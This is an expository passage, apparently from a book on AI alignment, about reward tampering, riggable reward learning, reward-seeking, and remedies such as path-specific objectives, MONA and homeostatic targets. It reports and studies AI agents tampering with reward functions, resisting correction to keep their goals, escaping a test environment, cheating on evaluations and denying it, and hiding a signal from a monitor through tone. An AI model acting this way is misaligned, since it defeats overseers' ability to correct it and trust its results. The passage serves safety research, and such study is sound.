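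An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. This test can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a small grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts out the wrong way round, with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares work as switches that flip the value of rocks or diamonds. Two chains lead from the agent's first action, $A_1$, to the next reward, $R_2$:

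$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2 .$$

The left-hand chain is the task, and the right-hand chain creates the incentive to tamper because the action can change the function that will score the next state. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should evaluate its plans with its current reward function. The agent then scores every future state with $F_1$, even if the function later changes. This removes the arrow from $F_2$ to $R_2$. Similarly, people who judge by their present tastes have no reason to take a drug that would make them enjoy staring at a wall.

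However, this leaves a longer chain in place:

$$A_1 \to F_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3 .$$

The function installed at step 2 will guide the agent's action at that step, which affects the state at step 3, and the agent still scores that state with $F_1$. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current function, even when a user wants to correct it. Shah's worry about a system that disables the process for updating its goals is an example.

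Another design removes the arrow from $F_2$ to $A_2$ in the agent's planning. The agent plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions, although that function may not. The agent then has no reason to change the function or protect it. In the game, the agent passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The table shows how each design performs with one rock and one diamond.

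| How the agent plans | What it does | Its own score | Score by the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| by whatever function is in place at each later step | flips a switch and delivers both | 2 | 0 |
| by its current function, allowing for changes in its later actions | avoids the user and delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| by its current function, ignoring changes in its later actions | accepts the correction and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

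The second agent never tampers with the switches but serves the user worst. The third does well only because the user is there to correct it, and it would not protect a good reward function from an accident. The analysis also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

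Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a version of the game in which the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image, since an agent that taped up the pictures can remember that they aren't diamonds. But the reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard if they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

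An agent that shares its camera with the reward function also has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs the camera to see. A coding agent that can work without its tests has no such reason to leave them alone. Another approach, path-specific objectives, specifies which causal paths an agent may gain from.

### Learning the reward while acting

Many systems start work without a finished reward function and learn one from people as they go. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when such a system can steer what it learns. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The child can earn a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor, because banking is easier to succeed in.

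If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, and it asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to learn. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career she names, the child still asks her, because it gets 9 that way and only 1 by asking its father. It does so even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under either reward function.

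If the child instead knows that its parents agree, but not on which career, asking either one simply reveals the answer. This process is uninfluenceable. The right reward function $R$ depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, and the agent's history $h$ of actions and observations matters only as evidence about that environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

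It isn't enough for the expected result to stay the same, as an intermediate case shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. The chance of a reward for White's victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

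Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a grid version of the career example, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one test, both parents would say "doctor". An agent that hadn't asked them treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it avoided its parents and went straight for the banker's money. It calculated a reward of 4.9 for this, but its true reward was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went for the stethoscope and received a reward of 0.9.

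That second agent used a counterfactual, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward function that someone writes down and puts in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

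The drawback is that people often want the system to respond to what they say now. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable process needs a lot of careful specification in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it in the imagined case. Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts definition has a similar flaw, because it uses an ambition the would-be poet had since lost to evaluate his assistant.

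This is a problem for the idea of alignment as continual steering, because the openness to correction that makes steering possible also lets the system affect its own target. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever replace that process. The agent then has no incentive to resist if people do replace the process.

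### Agents inside their environment

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent and an environment as two boxes, with actions going one way and observations and rewards coming back. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this picture with Alexei, a character who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so her actions can alter her own workings, and no fixed set of channels separates her from the world.

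Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and argue that our best theories of rational action mostly assume them. For a proxy objective, this assumption hides the reward channel. The two-box diagram shows the reward as an arrow that the agent receives but can't touch, whereas in an embedded system that arrow stands for files, cables and people, which the agent may be able to reach. This may be possible even in a video game. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves.

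Causal influence diagrams partly solve this problem by placing the reward function in the world, where actions can change it. They still assume separate time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations. More importantly, a diagram can rule out an incentive only if it includes every arrow. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A diagram of the intended test would have had no arrow from the agents to Hugging Face's computers.

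The two-box diagram is still useful for some systems. If a chatbot can only write text, and a separate computer grades it by a fixed rule, the chatbot can exploit flaws in the rule but can hardly rewrite it. The simplification becomes risky when a system can run code, edit files or use the internet, and when it is capable enough to find routes to the reward channel that its designers missed.

### Pursuing reward or shaped by it

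Everitt and colleagues' analysis covers agents that maximise the reward they observe. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training can produce a model that reliably earns reward without representing reward, just as evolution favoured animals that left more descendants even though most animals have no concept of descendants.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) therefore separates reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means working out what would earn reward and acting on it. The boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. A model could also be reward-seeking without hacking. It might notice that it could rig some tests, but solve the problem properly because it concludes that a grader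 would catch the rigging.

Whether a system seeks reward or has merely been shaped by it affects how well developers can prevent tampering. A system that doesn't seek reward will tend to tamper only if training rewarded tampering or something like it, so closing loopholes in the training environments should help a great deal. A reward-seeking system might exploit a new loophole the first time it finds one.

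Evidence of cheating can't settle the dispute, because either kind of model can learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to cheat in four games with built-in flaws, including one that allowed reward tampering. A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

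In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the job.

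| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If a model learned only that its grader liked some coding style, it might adopt the style because it assumed that users liked it too. Making the grader's preference conflict with the leadership's removes this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues also used neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. Models generally sided with the grader more often as training progressed, but their choices between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed little, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation.

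This is the best evidence so far that training can move a model from being shaped by reward towards pursuing it. But it comes from one training run, and from versions that OpenAI did not release. The absolute levels are also less informative than the differences, because both sets of documents made the early version much less likely to break its promise, perhaps by drawing its attention to honesty.

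The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly difficult to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Further experiments suggested that OpenAI's open models generalise reward hacking across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models do.

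Even when it shows a clear effect, Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that satisfies graders to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour equally. Redwood's later analysis, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes the score-chasing of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to these motives.

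### Why a trait spreads without a reward for it

Training can strengthen a trait that the reward function never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

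$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The trait spreads if training makes the answers that show it more likely. Suppose 20% of answers show the trait and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is $0.2 \times 1.5 - 0.2 = 0.1$, and the share of answers showing the trait rises to 30%. The calculation is the same whether the trait caused the high rewards or merely accompanied them.

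Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four answer choices. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time, which is better than random guessing, ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely tracked this change.

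A similar account may explain the spread of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose developers spread 1,000 updates over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment could be reinforced in about 100 updates. With 100 environments, that number falls to about 10. Working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000 updates in either case.

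The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. If this holds for large models, varied training has a drawback as a remedy for proxy failures. It makes narrow tricks less useful, but it favours a strategy that adapts to whatever proxy is in place. Reward hacking may also feed reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

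### How often current models cheat

According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. By December, several outlets had reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals.

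Those reports draw on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

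The large differences between models show that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. Small differences mean little, because if the test comes to about 125 runs per model, 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five. The test also covers behavior other than interference with the reward channel. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is closer to the boat's mistake than to tampering.

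Results also vary greatly between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 older models range from 0% to 13.9%. On a different benchmark, peralice (2026) measured rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, but the two models tie in Gray Swan's test.

In one environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. A model that pursued its graders' approval would react this way, but so would one that took the line as a hint about what the user wanted. In both cases, a low cheating rate in a test the model can recognise may not carry over to ordinary work.

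## Detecting a feedback path and limiting its use

Like tests that an AI model can recognise, records of a system in ordinary use can mislead its developers. The records may show no trace of a strong feedback path because something else is cancelling its effect. Before developers leave a path out of a control model, they need a better way to find out how strong it is. If it is strong, they may also want to stop the system from exploiting it.

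### Friedman's thermostat

Let $x$ be the quantity that a controller tries to hold at zero, $u$ the controller's action and $d$ an outside disturbance, with

$$x = a\,u + d .$$

In a car, $x$ could be the difference between actual and intended speed, $u$ the extra pressure on the accelerator, $d$ the effect of hills and $a$ the strength of the accelerator. A perfect driver sets $u = -d/a$, which keeps $x$ at $-d + d = 0$. Since $x$ never varies, it is uncorrelated with $u$, however large $a$ is.

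The economist Nick Rowe calls this Milton Friedman's thermostat. In a passage reproduced by Washington Monthly, he expects a good driver's records to show no correlation between speed and either the accelerator or the hills. In *Control and Correlation*, the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold (2022) imagine an alien who sees only such records and can hardly tell that the accelerator makes cars go faster.

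Adding the hills to the analysis doesn't help. A perfect driver's $u$ and $d$ always move in fixed proportion, so no regression can separate their effects. Nor does it help if the driver misjudges the engine. Suppose the driver believes the accelerator's strength is $\hat a$ and sets $u = -d/\hat a$. Then $d = -\hat a u$, and

$$x = (a - \hat a)\,u .$$

The records now show the driver's mistake instead of the engine's power. If a unit of pressure adds 10 mph but the driver thinks it adds 12, the slope is −2, and pressing the accelerator seems to slow the car.

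Real controllers usually respond to errors instead of anticipating disturbances, but the result is much the same. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a simple controller of this kind. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it directly affected and −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller could not sense. Even when an observer could measure disturbances that account for 90% of the variance, the sum of the output and the measured disturbances had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled quantity. The controller had left so little variation in that quantity that the unmeasured 10% obscured it, and a longer record would not have helped.

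Suppose a video platform keeps complaints level by recommending fewer angry videos whenever the news upsets its users. Its records would show no link between angry videos and complaints. An engineer might conclude that the videos do no harm and remove the adjustment, and complaints would then rise with the next bad news. When a system adjusts its actions to hold an outcome steady, a steady outcome is weak evidence that no path runs from those actions to the outcome.

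### Varying the output on purpose

An experimenter can detect the effect by adding a random amount $w$ to the controller's action. If $u = -d/a + w$, then $x = a\,w$, and the slope of $x$ against $w$ is exactly $a$. The experimenter has to record $w$ separately, because the slope against the whole action $u$ still gives the wrong value for $a$. With $a = 2$ and standard deviations of 10 for $d$ and 1 for $w$, the slope against $w$ is 2 and the slope against $u$ is 0.08. The drawback is that $x$ now varies, with a standard deviation of 2.

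A controller that reacts to errors will partly undo an experimenter's attempt to change the quantity it controls. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed next to a room thermostat. The temperature at the thermostat hardly changes, but the furnace runs less and the rest of the room gets colder, which would puzzle anyone who didn't know about the thermostat. An experimenter can overpower the controller, but that puts the system in a state it would not normally reach. If a gentler push barely moves a quantity that should have moved a lot, something is probably controlling it, and the experimenter can look for whatever changed to cancel the push.

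The video platform could turn off its adjustment for a random group of users and show them a fixed mix of videos, or it could give a group no recommendations at all. The news reaches everyone, so a difference between the groups is due to the recommendations. Velez and colleagues used the same principle when they compared covert and ordinary chatbots.

Comparing recipients with a held-out group can understate the effect of recommendations when people influence one another. If recommendations raise interest in a topic by 10 points among the people who receive them, and by 4 points among their friends in the held-out group, the comparison shows an effect of only 6 points. The experiment also has to last long enough for slow changes to appear, and it measures only the versions of the system that are tested.

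### Performative power

A developer who wants to rule out a path needs to know what any version of the system could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this for a firm with $n$ participants:

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_i,\ z_i(f))\big].$$

Here $z_i$ is participant $i$'s current data, such as hours of video watched, and $z_i(f)$ is what those data would be if the firm took action $f$. For each possible action, the formula averages the change across participants, and $P$ is the largest of these averages. Estimating $P$ doesn't require knowing the firm's goals or prices.

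The measure puts an upper limit on how much a firm could gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted only to existing data has a loss at most $4LP$ above the lowest the firm could achieve, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. If $L$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.01, steering could lower the loss by no more than 0.04. A firm with so little power can ignore the feedback path and still predict nearly as well as possible.

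A test of any one action gives a lower bound on $P$, because some other action might have a larger effect. Sometimes researchers can find a bound without running an experiment. When two search ads have almost equal scores, a tiny difference decides which appears first, so researchers can compare them almost as if their order were random. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier estimate of this kind, in which the top slot produced 0.0048 more clicks per impression than the second, a difference of 21%. If the ads one person sees don't affect what others click, the search engine's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

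But the guarantee about ignoring a path requires an upper bound, which such tests don't supply. They can show that a path is strong enough to matter, but even if every tested action has a weak effect, an untested action might have a much larger one. This gap between tested and possible effects is likely to widen as models become more capable and have more actions available. And because $P$ is an average, it can be small even when a few people are strongly affected, as could the averages in the persuasion experiments.

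Power also depends on people's alternatives. Parents who would spend £500 on unread books to get a child into one school would spend at most £100 if another school offered them a benefit worth £400. In a simple model with two competing firms, Hardt and colleagues find that each firm's power falls to zero.

They also warn that firms acting together can regain the power of a monopoly. If ten chatbots shared their users equally, a change in one would have a tenth of the average effect of the same change in all ten. Developers who use similar data and training methods could produce that larger effect without agreeing to, even though each would find little power when it tested its own chatbot.

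### Estimating feedback from successive models

A platform that retrains regularly may be able to estimate its influence from its own models. In Hardt's retraining equation, each new prediction is a stable signal plus $b$ times the previous prediction, if there is no penalty on large predictions. Subtracting one round from the next removes the signal, so three successive predictions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are enough:

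$$b = \frac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1}.$$

If the predictions for a video are 0, 1 and 1.5, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so the feedback strength $b$ is 0.5. The signal is then $f_2 - b f_1 = 1$. The estimate works even if retraining doesn't settle. For example, predictions of 0, 1 and 2.5 correctly give a feedback strength of 1.5. A penalty only multiplies the result by a known factor.

The subtraction works only if the signal and the feedback strength stay the same. Suppose the platform has no influence at all, but the video's appeal rises from 1 to 1.5 between the two rounds because its subject is in the news. The predictions are again 0, 1 and 1.5, and the formula gives a feedback strength of 0.5. Hardt shows that drift adds terms to the difference between rounds, and the models alone are not enough to separate these terms from feedback.

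The formula also fails once retraining has settled, because the models stop changing and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A platform could then give a random group of users a slightly altered model and compare their outcomes with other users'. This would also distinguish the model's influence from drift, since the news would affect both groups.

### Incentives that training can expose

Developers who find a strong feedback path can try to train the system so that it gains nothing from using the path. One common approach is to make training short-sighted. If a recommender learns only from the next click, it should get no credit for changing what readers will want next month. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this protection can fail even if nobody changes the reward.

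Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if exploiting it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. They tested this with a game in which an agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

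| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately than cooperating, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Training that optimizes only the present reward should therefore produce defection. If the agent learns to cooperate, the training has exposed it to the long-term incentive.

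Ordinary short-sighted training passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer procedure called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The updates to each agent still favoured defection, but agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the procedure compared them, so it copied them. This happened even when the procedure compared agents after every step, because an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step earlier and is already receiving the benefit.

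The incentive sometimes emerged without any outer procedure. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its experience came from cooperating after cooperation, for a reward of 0, or defecting after defection, for −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection.

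A company runs a similar outer procedure when it keeps whichever version of its recommender scores best after release, even if engineers trained every version on single clicks.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to whichever agent arrives next. In the game, swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every step. The method addresses the path through people and data. It assumes that the copies don't affect one another, so a company would need separate groups of users who have little contact with each other.

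Swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The simulated readers grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made the readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a developer who tested a weak system could have missed it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift. Later it made the recommender more accurate, and the readers' interests drifted further.

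### Scoring actions as if a path were cut

Farquhar and colleagues propose instead changing how training scores an action. They illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route.

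A path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person had stayed put. Let $Z$ be the part of the world that designers want to protect, $a$ the agent's action and $\bar a$ a default action such as waiting. If $Z_a$ is how the protected part develops after action $a$, then

$$\text{ordinary score} = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big], \qquad \text{path-specific score} = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

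The path-specific calculation treats the short way as blocked even after the agent pushes the person in, so pushing adds no reward and the agent goes the long way. The agent can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause, so it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident. Going the long way gives the agent a reward of 1 instead of 10. The lower reward is intended, because the measured reward leaves out the person's interests.

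The protected part could be a user's opinions, the target or the program that calculates the reward, so the method can in principle address feedback through any of them. Armstrong and colleagues' envelope counterfactual is a special case of this method. If the protected part is a person's preferences and the default is to do nothing, the method matches Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts definition and shares its weaknesses.

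In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected the readers' interests and tried three ways to estimate the default: simulating random recommendations, applying a simple rule for how interests change, and freezing interests at their initial values. All three slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused drift, because the simulated readers always came to like what they saw.

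Removing an incentive to change people therefore doesn't stop a system from changing them. The protected part of the world also has to be stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to be influenced by accident in a harmful way. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but doesn't break when used as a mallet. Political opinions may be stable in this sense, since people already face pressure from many sides. However, if the articles that most interest a reader would also radicalise them, an accurate recommender will radicalise the reader without any incentive to change opinions.

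Path-specific objectives also need a correct causal model, because they can limit the use of a path only if designers have included it. Suppose a recommender protects its readers' opinions, but the model has no variable for anxiety. Training can still reward the system for making readers anxious, because anxious readers check the news more often. Ordinary experiments can't supply all the numbers needed to calculate the score. It combines what the agent did with how the person would have developed if the agent had done something else, and the two never occur together. Except for effects within a single step, developers need a simulator or extra assumptions to calculate it.

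### Approval that looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that works without a causal model of the environment. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to raise the sum of present and future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

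MONA replaces the future rewards in the training objective with an approval score $A_t$, so training raises only $r_t + A_t$. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It rewards useful preparation, which training on $r_t$ alone would neglect. An agent that blocks a camera gets no credit for the later rewards this makes possible unless the overseer thinks blocking the camera is a good idea.

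Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to begin as a bad programmer, which may have influenced the strategies it tried.

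In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions but not those of the model trained with MONA. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

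The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the model to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it only through tone.

The third setting tests the reward channel directly. An agent on a grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with one box and score twice. MONA's one-step training did not produce this trick, which became more likely as the researchers lengthened the training horizon. When they made the approval less accurate, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which also gave it more opportunity to tamper.

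MONA can address paths through people, the target or the reward channel when using them takes more than one step. It assumes that the overseer approves an action based on whether it looks sensible beforehand, not on its outcome. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model complete each decision in the loan setting and used the result as the approval. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

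MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also win approval by misleading the overseer about an action's likely effects. Flattery usually takes only one step, so MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem. Developers can shorten the steps so that each is easier to judge, but a very capable system may be able to do serious harm in one short step.

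The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go this caution would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense when the measure of success is unreliable and people can judge individual steps well. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, since they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did great harm.

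The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that a company would also have to apply the same rule to its choice between agents as to the training of each one. If it trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the best results after a month of use, that selection would bring long-term outcomes back into training.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Developers could also limit how much of a quantity a system pursues. In *The Mind in the Wheel*, Slime Mold Time Mold argue that AI agents should hold quantities at target values instead of maximising a reward. People often call such agents homeostatic, by analogy with how a body regulates its temperature. Once a homeostatic agent reaches its targets, it has no further reason to act, unlike a maximiser, which always has a reason to seek more reward.

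Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender shows how stopping optimisation early could help. Maximising its proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement quality, left true utility at 14.1, below its starting value of 16. If the system took the same route but stopped when the proxy reached 10, the proxy score would be 4.1 points lower than at its maximum, but true utility would be 5.9 points higher, at its peak of 20.

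This success depends on setting the target at 10. With a target of 14, revenue and engagement would rise to 7 each, diversity and well-being would fall to 1 each, and utility would be back at 16. Even with a target of 10, the system could reach it in a way that leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a utility of only 10. A target reduces optimisation pressure but doesn't protect the attributes that the proxy leaves out. Designers could set a target for each of the four attributes, but then they would have to measure all of them.

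Human preference scores have no absolute level to aim for, so a developer would have to choose a relative target, such as a one-point lead over a reference answer. Training would stop at that target even if a higher score would reflect real improvement.

A regulator may also keep acting after it reaches its target, because it can't be certain of staying there. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability that a reading stays within range. If that probability is 99%, more resources might raise it to 99.9%, so the agent is now maximising a different quantity. A reader of Slime Mold Time Mold's essay raised a similar objection to its example of a postal system that minimises delivery time. Slime Mold Time Mold concedes that this system might stage a coup to stop people sending packages, but expects it to rest afterwards. The reader replied that it might seize as much matter as possible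 to make sure nobody could ever send one again.

The essay answers worries about power-seeking by noting that people and animals don't spend all their free time gathering resources. This is some evidence that regulators don't always seek more resources. But animals tire, and their rivals limit what they can take, so their behaviour is a weak guide to how a machine would behave if it calculated how to make its success more certain. Designers could tell the machine to stop planning once it finds a plan with a 99% chance of success, but it could still choose a harmful plan that meets that threshold.

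Slime Mold Time Mold warn against choosing a rate of growth as the quantity to control. A greenhouse system that has to double its plants every week would turn one plant into more than a billion in 30 weeks without ever exceeding its target.

Regulation doesn't remove any of the four feedback paths. The toy loop with a corruptible sensor and the one with a movable target were both regulators, and each reached zero measured error while leaving people short of the original goal. A modest target does reduce the incentive to tamper when honest work can easily reach it, because tampering then gains the system little. When honest work is difficult, changing the reading may be easier than changing the world, as it was for the worker at the nitroglycerin factory, who had a target to meet rather than a reward to maximise.
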